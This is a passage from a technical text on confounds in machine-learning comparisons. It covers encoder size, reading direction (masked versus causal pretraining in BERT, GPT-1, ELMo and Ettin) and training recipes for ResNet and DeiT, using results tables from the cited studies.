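Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, returns to these experiments and describes the problem as one of discriminant validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to (here, the quality of a coreference method) and not something else (the power of the language model beneath it). The thesis reports the same runs, so it is not independent confirmation, but it adds an example of rankings that change with the dataset. Link-Append beat LingMess on four of five test sets from outside OntoNotes but lost on the fifth, LitBank, by 64.3 to 65.5. Porada suggests this may be because LingMess marks fewer phrases,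 which hurts its score less on LitBank, where annotators marked only certain kinds of phrase.

### Matching size when the encoder cannot match

Link-Append has the highest published score, but it generates text, which DeBERTa cannot do. Porada and colleagues therefore could not use the same model in both kinds of system, and matched the number of parameters instead.

Link-Append scored much lower than LingMess at similar sizes. On the OntoNotes development set, Link-Append scored 66.2 with 582 million parameters and 66.5 with 1.23 billion, while LingMess scored 81.7 with 561 million. Porada and colleagues also trained LingMess with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa encoder, and it scored 82.5 on the test set. ASP, another decoder-based system, needed 11 billion parameters to reach the same score.

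This shows that size was a serious confound in the published table, but other differences remain. DeBERTa, mT5 and the Flan-T5 model under ASP had different pretraining, and decoder-based systems also differ in which context they can read, which is another confound. One of Link-Append's developers has noted that its accuracy rises unexpectedly sharply at the largest sizes, so its small versions are a poor guide to the large one. The 13-billion-parameter version still has the best test score, at 83.3. Porada and colleagues did not train an encoder-based system anywhere near that large, so it is unclear which approach would score higher at that size.

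### Few-shot classification: when a deeper encoder changes the ranking

In few-shot image classification, a system must recognize new classes from a few labelled examples. *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares six methods on five encoders, from a simple four-layer network to a 34-layer ResNet. Four of the methods use meta-learning, meaning they train on many small classification tasks. Another, Baseline, trains an ordinary classifier, freezes its encoder, and fits a new final layer to the few examples. Baseline++ does the same but classifies by the angle between vectors, which encourages images of one class to cluster tightly.

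These are their accuracies with five examples per class, on CUB and on mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 varied classes:

| Method | CUB, 4 layers | CUB, 34 layers | mini-ImageNet, 4 layers | mini-ImageNet, 34 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.2 | 84.3 | 62.5 | 73.5 |
| Baseline++ | 79.3 | 84.5 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
| MatchingNet | 75.3 | 86.5 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| ProtoNet | 76.4 | 87.9 | 64.2 | 74.7 |
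| MAML | 75.8 | 83.5 | 62.7 | 65.9 |
| RelationNet | 77.8 | 83.2 | 66.6 | 69.6 |
| Best minus worst | 15.2 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 10.3 |

Every method does better with the deeper encoder on both datasets. On CUB, the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 15.2 points with four layers to 4.7 with 34. Higher scores explain only part of this, because the relative difference in errors also shrinks. The worst method makes 73% more errors than the best with four layers and 39% more with 34.

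Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a deeper encoder already provides part of the methods' benefit. Baseline++ helps by pulling images of the same class together, and they found that deeper networks do this anyway. Baseline++ beats Baseline by 15.2 points with four layers but by only 0.2 with 34. A paper that introduced Baseline++ on the small network could accurately report a large gain that would nearly disappear with a better encoder.

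On mini-ImageNet the gaps grow instead. RelationNet is 4.1 points ahead of Baseline with four layers and 3.8 behind with 34, an interaction of −7.9. Baseline rises from last place to third. Chen and colleagues suggest that mini-ImageNet's new classes differ more from the training classes, so it helps to fit a new classifier to them, as Baseline does. In line with this, when they trained 18-layer encoders on mini-ImageNet and tested them on birds, Baseline beat all four meta-learning methods.

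Better encoders do not always make methods perform equally. They did on one dataset, but they widened the gaps on the other. The experiment also confounds depth with image size, because the ResNets received larger images (224 pixels across, compared with 84 for the four-layer network). Some of the apparent effect of depth may therefore come from image size. The margins of error, all below one point, reflect the random choice of test tasks but not the variation from retraining with new seeds.

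### Recent encoder swaps

*VT-FSL* (2025) replaced ProtoNet's standard ResNet-12 encoder with Visformer-T, a more advanced network. ProtoNet's few-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet rose from 62.39 to 62.48 with one example per class and fell from 80.53 to 79.78 with five. The paper's own method, also on Visformer-T, scored 83.66 with one example, so the encoder cannot explain its 21-point lead over ProtoNet. But the method also uses text from a language model, which ProtoNet does not, so the lead partly reflects this extra information.

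Differences between strong encoders can be too small to detect. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) compared four pathology encoders on four tasks of recognizing brain diseases, and none of the 48 comparisons between encoders was significant after correction for the number of tests. But the study had too little data to rule out differences of the size it observed, so a difference between encoders could still explain a lead of that size that another paper credits to its method.

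In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), the gain clearly comes from its proposed method, a way to train sentence encoders to judge whether two answers to a question are equivalent. The paper applies the method to six encoders with the same data and settings. After training, their scores were within 0.009 of each other on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and even the lowest-scoring one beat the best encoder without this training. This is much stronger evidence than a single result on the newest encoder would have been.

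Sometimes the best encoder depends on the method. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026) tested several encoders with several methods of combining the slices of a brain scan, and the best encoder varied with the combining method. Averaging the slices matched or beat more complicated methods on all the public datasets.

Swapping an encoder can also introduce a new confound, because the replacement has to connect to the rest of the system. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) tested different image encoders in two models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, the best replacement cut prediction error by 42–43% compared with the original encoder. But error fell by about 50% when the original encoder went through the same connecting layers as the replacements. The improvement therefore came from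 the connecting layers, and the replacement encoder was, if anything, slightly worse than the original.

Even two rows that name the same encoder may use different weights. In the EEG study from the previous section, the encoder had random weights because of a single setting. Johny and Sankoorikal found that the adapted system's code loaded the pretrained weights only if the user turned this setting on. None of the supplied configuration files turned it on, and the instructions never mentioned it. A reader could not have noticed this from the results table.

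## Reading direction: left to right, right to left, or both

Two language models can have the same layers, size and training text and still differ in which words they use to interpret each word. An encoder such as BERT uses the words on both sides. A decoder, which writes text one token at a time, uses only the words that come before. Direction is easily confounded with other features because new models tend to change several things at once. When BERT outperformed two earlier models, GPT-1 and ELMo, the paper *BERT* attributed most of the improvement to reading in both directions and to the training tasks that made this possible. But BERT had also trained on more text than GPT-1 or ELMo.

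### Causal and masked training

Most current language models are Transformers, networks that give every token a vector and revise it layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention mixes the vectors of other tokens into each token's vector. An attention mask sets which tokens may contribute to which. A causal mask gives every later token a weight of zero, so the third token's vector draws only on the first three tokens. This holds for any number of layers, because the earlier tokens' vectors contain nothing from later ones either. A bidirectional mask lets every token contribute to every other.

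In the sentence "The bank was steep and muddy", a model with a causal mask builds its vector for "bank" from "The bank" alone, which could mean a lender or the side of a river. Its vector for the last word can draw on the whole sentence. We might therefore expect such a model to do fairly well at labelling a whole text, since it can use the last token's vector, but worse at tasks that need a good vector for every word.

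Causal training teaches a model to predict the next token. The model processes a text of T tokens with the causal mask and uses the vector at each position to assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the sum of the penalties for the tokens that actually came next:

L_causal = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T

The penalty for a token is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, and the penalty grows as the probability falls. Right-to-left training works the same way, except that the model predicts each token from the ones after it instead of the ones before it.

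This objective does not work with a bidirectional mask, because the model could simply copy the next token from its input. Masked training solves the problem by hiding some tokens and asking the model to restore them:

L_masked = −Σ log p(x_i | x̃), summed over the positions i in M

Here M is the set of chosen positions and x̃ is the text after the changes at those positions. BERT's developers chose 15% of positions at random. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. The mask symbol never appears when the model is later fine-tuned on a task, so they did not use it for every chosen token. The exact mixture mattered little. Across six mixtures, accuracy after fine-tuning on MNLI, a GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, stayed between 83.6 and 84.4.

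The two objectives also provide different amounts of training signal from the same text. Each BERT training step covers 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. A causal model predicts nearly all of them, while a masked model predicts only about 20,000. Over a million such steps, the causal model makes about 131 billion predictions and the masked model about 20 billion. The causal model reaches 20 billion after about 150,000 steps.

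"The same training" can mean training on the same text or training on the same number of predictions. A masked model needs several times as much text as a causal one to make as many predictions. This difference is part of the method if the goal is to get the better model from a fixed amount of text, but it is a confound if the goal is to find out whether context from both sides is more useful in itself. In that case, comparing models trained on the same text puts the masked model at a disadvantage.

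### How ELMo joined two one-way models

ELMo, released shortly before BERT, used both sides differently, with two separate networks, one trained from left to right and the other from right to left. Both were LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text one token at a time. ELMo joined the two vectors for each token end to end. In the example, one half of the vector for "bank" comes from "The bank" and the other from "bank was steep and muddy".

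The joined vector therefore contains information from both sides, but each network computes its half without using the other's information. BERT combines the two sides in every layer. *BERT* gives this as a reason to expect better results, and adds that two networks require twice as much computation as one. It also notes a problem with question answering. If the question comes before the passage, the right-to-left network processes the passage without any information about the question.

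### BERT, GPT-1 and ELMo in the same setup

Published averages on GLUE were 79.1 for the smaller BERT, 74.4 for GPT-1 and 70.3 for ELMo. (BERT's own table gives slightly higher averages because it counts two versions of the MNLI test separately.)

GPT-1 is a left-to-right Transformer, and BERT's developers made their smaller model the same size so that the two could be compared. But the models differed in more than reading direction. GPT-1 trained on 800 million words of books, and BERT trained on those plus 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Both trained for a million steps, but BERT's batches were four times as large. BERT's developers also picked the best fine-tuning learning rate for each task, while GPT-1 was fine-tuned with one rate throughout. ELMo differed even more, because it was built from LSTMs and stayed frozen while a separate network for each task learned to use its vectors.

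Nityasya and colleagues retrained all three approaches with BERT's text, tokenizer and 110-million-parameter Transformer, changing only the attention mask and the loss. They used about the same amount of compute to tune each model's pretraining learning rate. For each task, they fine-tuned the whole network with 42 combinations of learning rate, batch size and seed, then submitted the model with the best validation score to the GLUE server.

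| Model | Published GLUE average | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-1, left to right | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| The same, right to left | – | 74.6 |
| ELMo (a variant in the rerun) | 70.3 | 76.8 |
| Left-to-right and right-to-left models combined | – | 76.3 |
| Two left-to-right models combined | – | 75.6 |

BERT's lead over ELMo shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.2. Most of the change comes from the ELMo variant, which scores 6.5 points above the published system. Nityasya and colleagues credit this gain to the Transformer, the larger training text and the fine-tuning of the whole network, all of which BERT already had. The other 1.1 points come from the BERT rerun, which scored below the original. More than half of that shortfall is on RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples, so the shortfall may be partly noise.

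The lead over GPT-1 shrinks less, from 4.7 points to 2.6. Even this may overstate the change, because the left-to-right model's MNLI score of 87.4 looks like an error. It is higher than the BERT rerun's score (84.5) and the published score of the much larger version of BERT (86.7). No other rerun with a left-to-right component scores above 83.7, and the right-to-left model scores 82.0.

In a similar experiment by BERT's developers, the left-to-right model scored 82.1 on MNLI. If that is roughly the right value here too, the left-to-right average drops to 74.7, and 3.3 of the 4.7 points remain. The correction would also affect Nityasya and colleagues' finding that combining two left-to-right models helps much less than combining models with opposite directions. The printed averages put the gain from a second left-to-right model at 0.2 points, but with the lower MNLI score it would be 0.9,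 compared with 1.6 for a right-to-left partner. The opposite direction would still help, but part of the gain would come from simply having a second model.

The ELMo result needs some qualification as well. The original ELMo joined vectors, while the variant averages the two networks' probabilities for each label y and fine-tunes both networks together to minimize

−log(½ p_left-to-right(y | x) + ½ p_right-to-left(y | x))

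In preliminary tests, this scored about half a point higher than joining the vectors. The variant contains two full networks, so it has twice as many parameters as BERT and needs twice as much pretraining. A team with a fixed computing budget would have to account for that before concluding that ELMo's approach comes within 1.2 points of BERT's.

All of these scores are from GLUE, where the model gives one answer for a sentence or a pair of sentences. A left-to-right model can base that answer on its last token, so GLUE may be a relatively easy test for it.

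### Classification and span extraction

*BERT* includes a left-to-right control model trained on the same text and with the same settings as BERT. The control was trained without next-sentence prediction, a second pretraining task in which BERT judged whether one passage followed another, so the fair comparison is with a version of BERT that also lacks this task.

| Task | Both directions | Left to right | Left to right, with added two-way layer |
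|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 83.9 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 84.9 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 92.6 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 86.5 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 87.9 | 77.8 | 84.9 |

In SQuAD, a span-extraction test, the model must mark the first and last words of the answer, so it needs a useful vector for every word of the passage. The left-to-right model is 10.1 points behind on SQuAD, but less than 2 points behind on three of the four classification tasks.

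MRPC is the exception, with a gap of 9 points. It has only about 3,500 training examples, and the left-to-right model used settings chosen for BERT. When Nityasya and colleagues tuned each model separately, the gap on MRPC was 4.3 points, though on a different metric.

For the last column, BERT's developers put a small untrained LSTM that reads in both directions on top of the left-to-right model and fine-tuned the two together. This recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points lost on SQuAD. Most of the deficit therefore came from the missing right-hand context during the task, and a smaller part from one-way pretraining.

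Later experiments have tried to isolate the effect of pretraining. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models with between 210 million and 1 billion parameters. For the main comparison, every model read the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. All of the models, including the causal ones, could read in both directions during fine-tuning. These are the results for 610 million parameters, with 40% of tokens masked:

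| Task | Masked | Causal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.42 | 91.10 | 0.32 |
| MNLI | 82.59 | 75.49 | 7.10 |
| SQuAD | 77.76 | 69.42 | 8.34 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.63 | 56.44 | 14.19 |
| Retrieval, average of three datasets | 79.55 | 76.20 | 3.35 |
| Finding names, average of three datasets | 92.21 | 92.69 | −0.48 |

With the causal mask removed, the gap on SQuAD is not much larger than the one on MNLI. It is larger on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage does not answer. But the causal model's 56.44 is close to 50, roughly what a model would score by marking every question unanswerable. Fine-tuning lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples each, which may be too short for a causal model to learn to use the right-hand context, so more fine-tuning might narrow the gap.

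In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) trained encoders and decoders of matched size on the same Japanese or English text. In one set of tests, they left the causal mask on during fine-tuning. Among the English models with 0.5 billion parameters, the encoder led the decoder by 7.2 points on MNLI and 21.6 on SQuAD. Encoders also led among the larger English models and at both sizes in Japanese, by 6 to 8 points on sentence inference and 17 to 19 on span extraction.

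Direction seems to matter more for span extraction than for classification, especially when the model must read one way while doing the task. Much more pretraining may not make up for reading one way. Okada and colleagues ran the same tests on a Japanese and English decoder with 0.5 billion parameters, which had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as their own encoder. In Japanese, the decoder scored 4.4 points higher than the encoder on sentence inference but 1.6 points lower on span extraction. In English, it scored higher on both.

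The gap varies between classification tasks, though. In the experiments by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, it is 0.4 points on SST-2 and 12.5 on MNLI at 1 billion parameters. Causal models also do about as well as masked ones at finding names, even though that task needs a vector for each word. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognizing a name depends less on the wider context, but they did not test this explanation.

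They also describe the causal model's lead on names at 610 million parameters as substantial, but that lead depends on the masking rate. The causal model scores 92.69. The masked model scores 92.21 with 40% of tokens hidden and 92.79, slightly higher than the causal model, with 20% hidden. The masking rate is an extra setting to tune in masked models, and a poor choice can be mistaken for an effect of reading direction.

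### How long the models train

Because a causal model learns from every token, it may have an advantage when training is short. This may be why BERT's lead over the left-to-right model fell to 0.5 points when Nityasya and colleagues trained both for 200,000 steps instead of a million. At that length, the combination of a left-to-right and a right-to-left model beat BERT by 75.9 to 74.8, although it again used two networks. The researchers simulated scarce computing power by stopping training early, so the result may not apply to languages with little text, where a model would have to train on the same text many times.

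Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues followed the same change in more detail by fine-tuning their 610-million-parameter models from several points in pretraining. Each score is an average over three datasets.

| Tokens read | Classification, masked | Classification, causal | Retrieval, masked | Retrieval, causal | Question answering, masked | Question answering, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
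| 12 billion | 72.5 | 78.6 | 54.5 | 65.2 | 27.9 | 34.3 |
| 24 billion | 81.4 | 80.6 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| 47 billion | 85.6 | 82.7 | 76.2 | 75.6 | 48.4 | 40.8 |
| 95 billion | 86.4 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 57.9 | 42.0 |

Causal training was better at all three kinds of task after 12 billion tokens, but the result was reversed by 95 billion, so a paper's conclusion would have depended on when training stopped. On classification, the masked model overtook the causal one somewhere between 12 and 24 billion tokens. In the other experiment, the two approaches were nearly level on GLUE after 200,000 steps, or about 26 billion tokens. The models and texts differ, so the close agreement may be partly luck, but in both experiments the effect of direction depended on the length of training.

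The early advantage suggests training first with one objective and then with the other. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one model for 10,000 causal steps and then 32,000 masked ones. It beat a model trained for 42,000 masked steps by 0.9 points on classification and 5.0 on question answering, and the two scored about the same on retrieval. In this case, choosing between purely causal and purely masked training would have left out the best option.

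### The Ettin pairs

Ettin, whose encoders were UltraBERT's strongest GLUE baseline, also includes decoders. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes. The two models in each pair have the same layers and learning rate and trained on the same text. They differ only in the attention mask and the objective. Models of most sizes trained on about 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as in the previous experiment.

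A shared recipe could still favor encoders or decoders, and this one began as a recipe for an encoder, ModernBERT. Weller and colleagues therefore compared both their encoders and their decoders with outside models. The 150-million-parameter encoder averaged 88.9 on GLUE, compared with 88.4 for ModernBERT. The largest decoder averaged 59.0 on ten decoder tests, compared with 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. These results rule out an obviously weak decoder, but they don't prove that the recipe suits both equally.

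| Parameters | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Retrieval, encoder | Retrieval, decoder | Decoder tests, encoder | Decoder tests, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
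| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

The encoder leads at every size, by 1.9 to 3.6 points on MNLI and by about 2 points on retrieval. The decoder leads on the tests designed for decoders, and its lead grows from 1.3 points to 8.3. These tests require an encoder to generate text by filling in mask symbols at the end of the input, which it was not trained to do. Even so, the 400-million-parameter encoder outscores the matching decoder 35.6 to 33.6 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

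The smaller gaps at 1 billion parameters are hard to interpret because Weller and colleagues lacked the computing power to train that pair fully, and used only a third as much text. The gap may have narrowed because the models were larger or because they trained for less time. Their headline comparison, in which a 400-million-parameter encoder beats a 1-billion-parameter decoder on MNLI, has the same problem, since the two models differ in amount of training text as well as reading direction. A better comparison is between the 150-million-parameter encoder and the 400-million-parameter decoder, which trained on the same amount of text. The encoder scored a point higher on MNLI, and the two were level on retrieval.

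The Ettin results conflict with the earlier ones on whether a decoder makes a good starting point for an encoder. Weller and colleagues trained their finished decoders on another 50 billion tokens with a form of masked training. At 400 million parameters, the converted decoder scored 87.6 on MNLI, far below the encoder's 91.3 and slightly below the decoder it came from. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did something similar with their 610-million-parameter causal model, using about 52 billion tokens. It scored 84.0 on MNLI, compared with 83.3 for a masked model trained for equally long.

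Weller and colleagues think the second result arises from the small amount of text, since causal training has its advantage early on. That fits the results above. But masked training also made up about a third of the total in one conversion and about 2% in the other. Weller and colleagues also hid 15% of the tokens instead of 40% and had the model predict each hidden token from the vector before it. With so many differences, the comparison between the two studies is itself confounded.

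The conversion worked better for retrieval. Weller and colleagues conclude that the converted decoder still falls short of an encoder, and at 400 million parameters it scores 0.8 points lower. At 17 million and 1 billion parameters, however, it is within 0.1 points of the encoder.

### Why decoders lead embedding leaderboards

Developers use sentence embeddings, single vectors for whole sentences or passages, for retrieval and other tasks. Weller and colleagues found in 2025 that the top models on MTEB, the best-known leaderboard for embeddings, were adapted from decoders and had 7 billion parameters or more. These models are much larger than typical encoders and have trained on much more text, so their ranking doesn't show that decoders produce better embeddings. Many are also no longer one-way models, because developers often remove the causal mask when they adapt a decoder.

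Okada and colleagues separated the effect of model type from that of the amount of pretraining. They trained encoders and decoders from scratch at two sizes, using 10 billion tokens for the models with 0.5 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens for those with 1 billion. They then removed the decoders' causal masks and trained all the models to embed related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart. Finally, they gave the same embedding training to the decoder already pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. Each score is an average over five kinds of task.

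| Language and parameters | Encoder from scratch | Decoder from scratch | Decoder with 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 0.5 billion | 62.07 | 57.13 | 62.81 |
| Japanese, 1 billion | 63.51 | 61.50 | 66.36 |
| English, 0.5 billion | 53.66 | 52.12 | 56.54 |
| English, 1 billion | 54.77 | 52.93 | 57.56 |

A leaderboard with only the first and last columns would show the decoder ahead in every row. The middle column is the missing score. For the smaller Japanese models, it divides the decoder's lead as follows:

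62.81 − 62.07 = (57.13 − 62.07) + (62.81 − 57.13) = −4.94 + 5.68 = 0.74

With equal pretraining, choosing a decoder lowers the score by 4.94 points. The much longer pretraining raises it by 5.68, so the decoder ends up slightly ahead. The other three rows show the same pattern, except that the decoder lowers the score by less and the longer pretraining raises it by 4.4 to 4.9 points. So decoders can lead an embedding leaderboard even if reading in only one direction during pretraining hurts them. Someone choosing a model today may still do best with an adapted decoder, because another organization has already paid for its pretraining.

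Japanese retrieval is an exception even to that. The smaller encoder scored 61.11 after 10 billion tokens, while the decoder scored 55.47 with 10 trillion tokens.

The amount of text alone may not explain the 5.68 points. Okada and colleagues also adapted two other English decoders of about the same size, one trained on about 100 billion tokens and the other on 18 trillion. The one trained on far less text scored slightly higher, at about 57.7 compared with about 57.2. The two differ in architecture and training text, and Okada and colleagues suspect that the quality and mix of the text also matter.

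The models trained from scratch also differ in more than reading direction. The encoder follows ModernBERT's design, in which two out of three layers attend only to nearby tokens, while the decoder follows Llama's. To see how much such details matter, Okada and colleagues trained English decoders with two other designs. The encoder led these by 1.0 and 1.9 points, compared with 1.5 for the Llama design. It beat all three decoders, but its lead varied by 0.9 points, almost as much as the smallest lead. They tried only one encoder design.

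Okada and colleagues' results on length of training are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In English, their smaller encoder was 2.1 points ahead after about a quarter of its pretraining, and its lead then shrank to 1.5. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found the opposite trend on retrieval, where the causal model led by almost 10 points after a similar amount of training, 2.4 billion tokens, and later fell behind. One possible reason is the training after pretraining, in which Okada and colleagues used about 45 million pairs and triplets of English texts and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used at most 32,000 examples. The different designs of the encoder and decoder could also have contributed.

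Okada and colleagues did not train an encoder on 10 trillion tokens, so their results don't show whether encoders keep their advantage at that scale. The closest evidence comes from the Ettin pairs, where encoders are still about 2 points ahead of decoders on retrieval after 2 trillion tokens. Weller and colleagues predict that an encoder with 3 billion parameters would beat the decoders with 7 billion or more at the top of MTEB, but they are extrapolating from models with at most 1 billion parameters.

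## Training data and training recipe

An architecture specifies a network's layers and how they connect, but training determines the values of its weights. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore score very differently if their builders used different data or training recipes. A recipe consists of the optimizer, the length of training, any alterations to the training examples, and related settings. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) observe that researchers often introduce a new architecture together with less publicized changes to the recipe, and sometimes compare it with an older architecture trained with an older recipe.

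### ResNet-50 with the recipes of 2015 and 2021

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer image network from 2015 that has long served as a baseline. It is usually tested on ImageNet, where a network trains on about 1.28 million photographs and then assigns each of 50,000 others to one of 1,000 classes. The original training recipe gave an accuracy of 75.3%. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the same layers, changed the recipe, and reached 80.4%.

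| | 2015 recipe | 2021 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 90 | 600 |
| Photographs per training step | 256 | 2,048 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | LAMB |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut to a tenth every 30 passes | 0.005, lowered smoothly |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
| Augmentation | Standard crops and flips | The same, plus RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and repeated augmentation |
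| Regularization | Weight decay | Stronger weight decay, label smoothing, stochastic depth |
| Accuracy | 75.3 | 80.4 |

Most of the additions make it harder for the network to memorize the training photographs. Mixup blends two photographs, CutMix pastes part of one onto another, and RandAugment applies random distortions such as color changes. Repeated augmentation puts several altered copies of a photograph in the same batch. Stochastic depth skips random layers during training, and label smoothing sets the target probability for the right class slightly below 1. Weight decay, which was also in the old recipe, keeps the weights small.

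The recipe changes the loss because of the blended photographs. Cross-entropy makes the network divide a total probability of 1 among the classes. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a blend of a cat and a dog can count fully as both.

Wightman and colleagues measured the variation between training runs by training ResNet-50 with 100 different seeds, using a 300-pass version of the recipe. The scores ranged from 79.50 to 79.98, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 5.1-point gain is about fifty times that standard deviation, so differences between seeds cannot explain it. The 80.4 score is slightly high, since ten seeds of the full recipe averaged 80.24. The researchers also chose their settings using scores on the same 50,000 photographs, which probably inflated the result a little, but not by several points.

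Longer training explains only part of the gain. A version trained for 100 passes on smaller images scored 78.1, which is 2.8 points above the original recipe with about the same number of passes.

Single ingredients usually matter less than the whole recipe. In the 300-pass version, going back to the old loss lowered the score by about half a point, and dropping repeated augmentation lowered it by 0.3. Reducing the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.002 had a larger effect than those two changes combined, lowering the score by 1.6 points.

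Earlier papers had reported accuracies from 75.2% to 79.5% for the same network, ResNet-50. A new architecture with 79% accuracy would have scored almost four points above ResNet-50 or half a point below it, depending on which paper supplied the baseline.

The recipe matters much less once the network is fine-tuned on other data. Wightman and colleagues took two ResNet-50s, one trained with the new recipe and one with PyTorch's default recipe, and fine-tuned both on five image collections other than ImageNet. The new recipe led by 4.3 points on ImageNet but by only 0 to 0.7 points on the other collections. Three of those scores were already above 92%, which left little room to improve. Even so, the recipe seems to be a more serious confound when papers compare networks on ImageNet than when they use them as encoders for another task.

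### Ingredients that depend on one another

Bello and colleagues made similar changes to ResNet-200, a deeper network in the same family, and recorded the ImageNet accuracy after each step. Each score is the average of two runs.

| Change, in the order added | Difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | – | 79.0 |
| Smoothly falling learning rate | +0.3 | 79.3 |
| 350 passes instead of 90 | −0.5 | 78.8 |
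| Averaging the weights over time | +0.3 | 79.1 |
| Label smoothing | +1.3 | 80.4 |
| Stochastic depth | +0.2 | 80.6 |
| RandAugment | +0.4 | 81.0 |
| Dropout in the last layer | −0.3 | 80.7 |
| Weaker weight decay | +1.5 | 82.2 |
| Squeeze-and-Excitation (architecture) | +0.7 | 82.9 |
| ResNet-D (architecture) | +0.5 | 83.4 |

Training methods alone added 3.2 points, about three quarters of the total improvement. But Bello and colleagues compared a complete overhaul of the training with two small, well-known changes to the architecture. Their result shows how much an old training recipe can hold a network back, but it doesn't show that training generally matters three times as much as architecture.

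The measured gain from each step also depends on the order in which the steps are added. Longer training lowered the score at first because the network overfitted, and it helped only with more regularization. Dropout, another form of regularization, lowered the score until the researchers weakened the weight decay. In a separate test, weakening the weight decay lowered ResNet-200's score by 0.8 points without any of the added regularization and raised it by 0.2 with it. That gain is far smaller than the 1.5 points in the table, so the contribution of any single step is uncertain. A researcher who added these ingredients to the old recipe one at a time could have rejected several that help in combination.

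An outdated recipe can also exaggerate the progress from one architecture to the next. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) present TuNAS, a system that designs networks automatically. Before testing TuNAS, they retrained some existing networks for mobile devices with a single recipe. People designed MobileNetV2 by hand, while automatic searches produced the other two networks in this table.

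| Network | Published accuracy | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| MnasNet-B1 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| ProxylessNAS | 74.6 | 74.9 |

MobileNetV2 gained 1.3 points, much more than the 0.1-point spread between runs. MnasNet's lead over it fell from 2.5 points to 1.2, and ProxylessNAS's fell from 2.6 to 1.6. Bender and colleagues conclude that some of the progress credited to automatic search probably came from better training and some of it was real. MnasNet and ProxylessNAS are also about 9% slower than MobileNetV2, so part of their remaining lead may come from doing more computation.

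### Why one shared recipe may not rank two architectures

Wightman and colleagues summarize the problem in a formula:

accuracy(model) = f(A, T, N)

Here A is the architecture, T is the training recipe, and N is noise, which includes the luck of picking the best result from many settings. If the architecture is the method under test, T is part of the setup. Training every network with the same recipe controls T, but that recipe may suit some architectures better than others. Ideally, each architecture A would be trained with T*(A), the recipe that gives it the highest score. Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can search every possible recipe.

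"ResNet Strikes Back" shows how training recipes can confound a comparison of architectures, using ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, an image Transformer of about the same size. Considerable effort went into finding a good recipe for each, A2 for ResNet-50 and T2 for DeiT-S, with the same batch size and 300 passes over the training data. The paper then trains both networks with each recipe and tests them on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 photographs.

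| | ImageNet, A2 | ImageNet, T2 | ImageNet-V2, A2 | ImageNet-V2, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S by 0.3 points when both are trained with the A2 recipe, but DeiT-S wins by 1.2 points when both are trained with T2. Two papers could therefore each train both networks with the same recipe and reach opposite conclusions about which network is better. Testing the recipes on a single network wouldn't establish which recipe is better overall either, because ResNet-50 does better with A2 and DeiT-S does better with T2.

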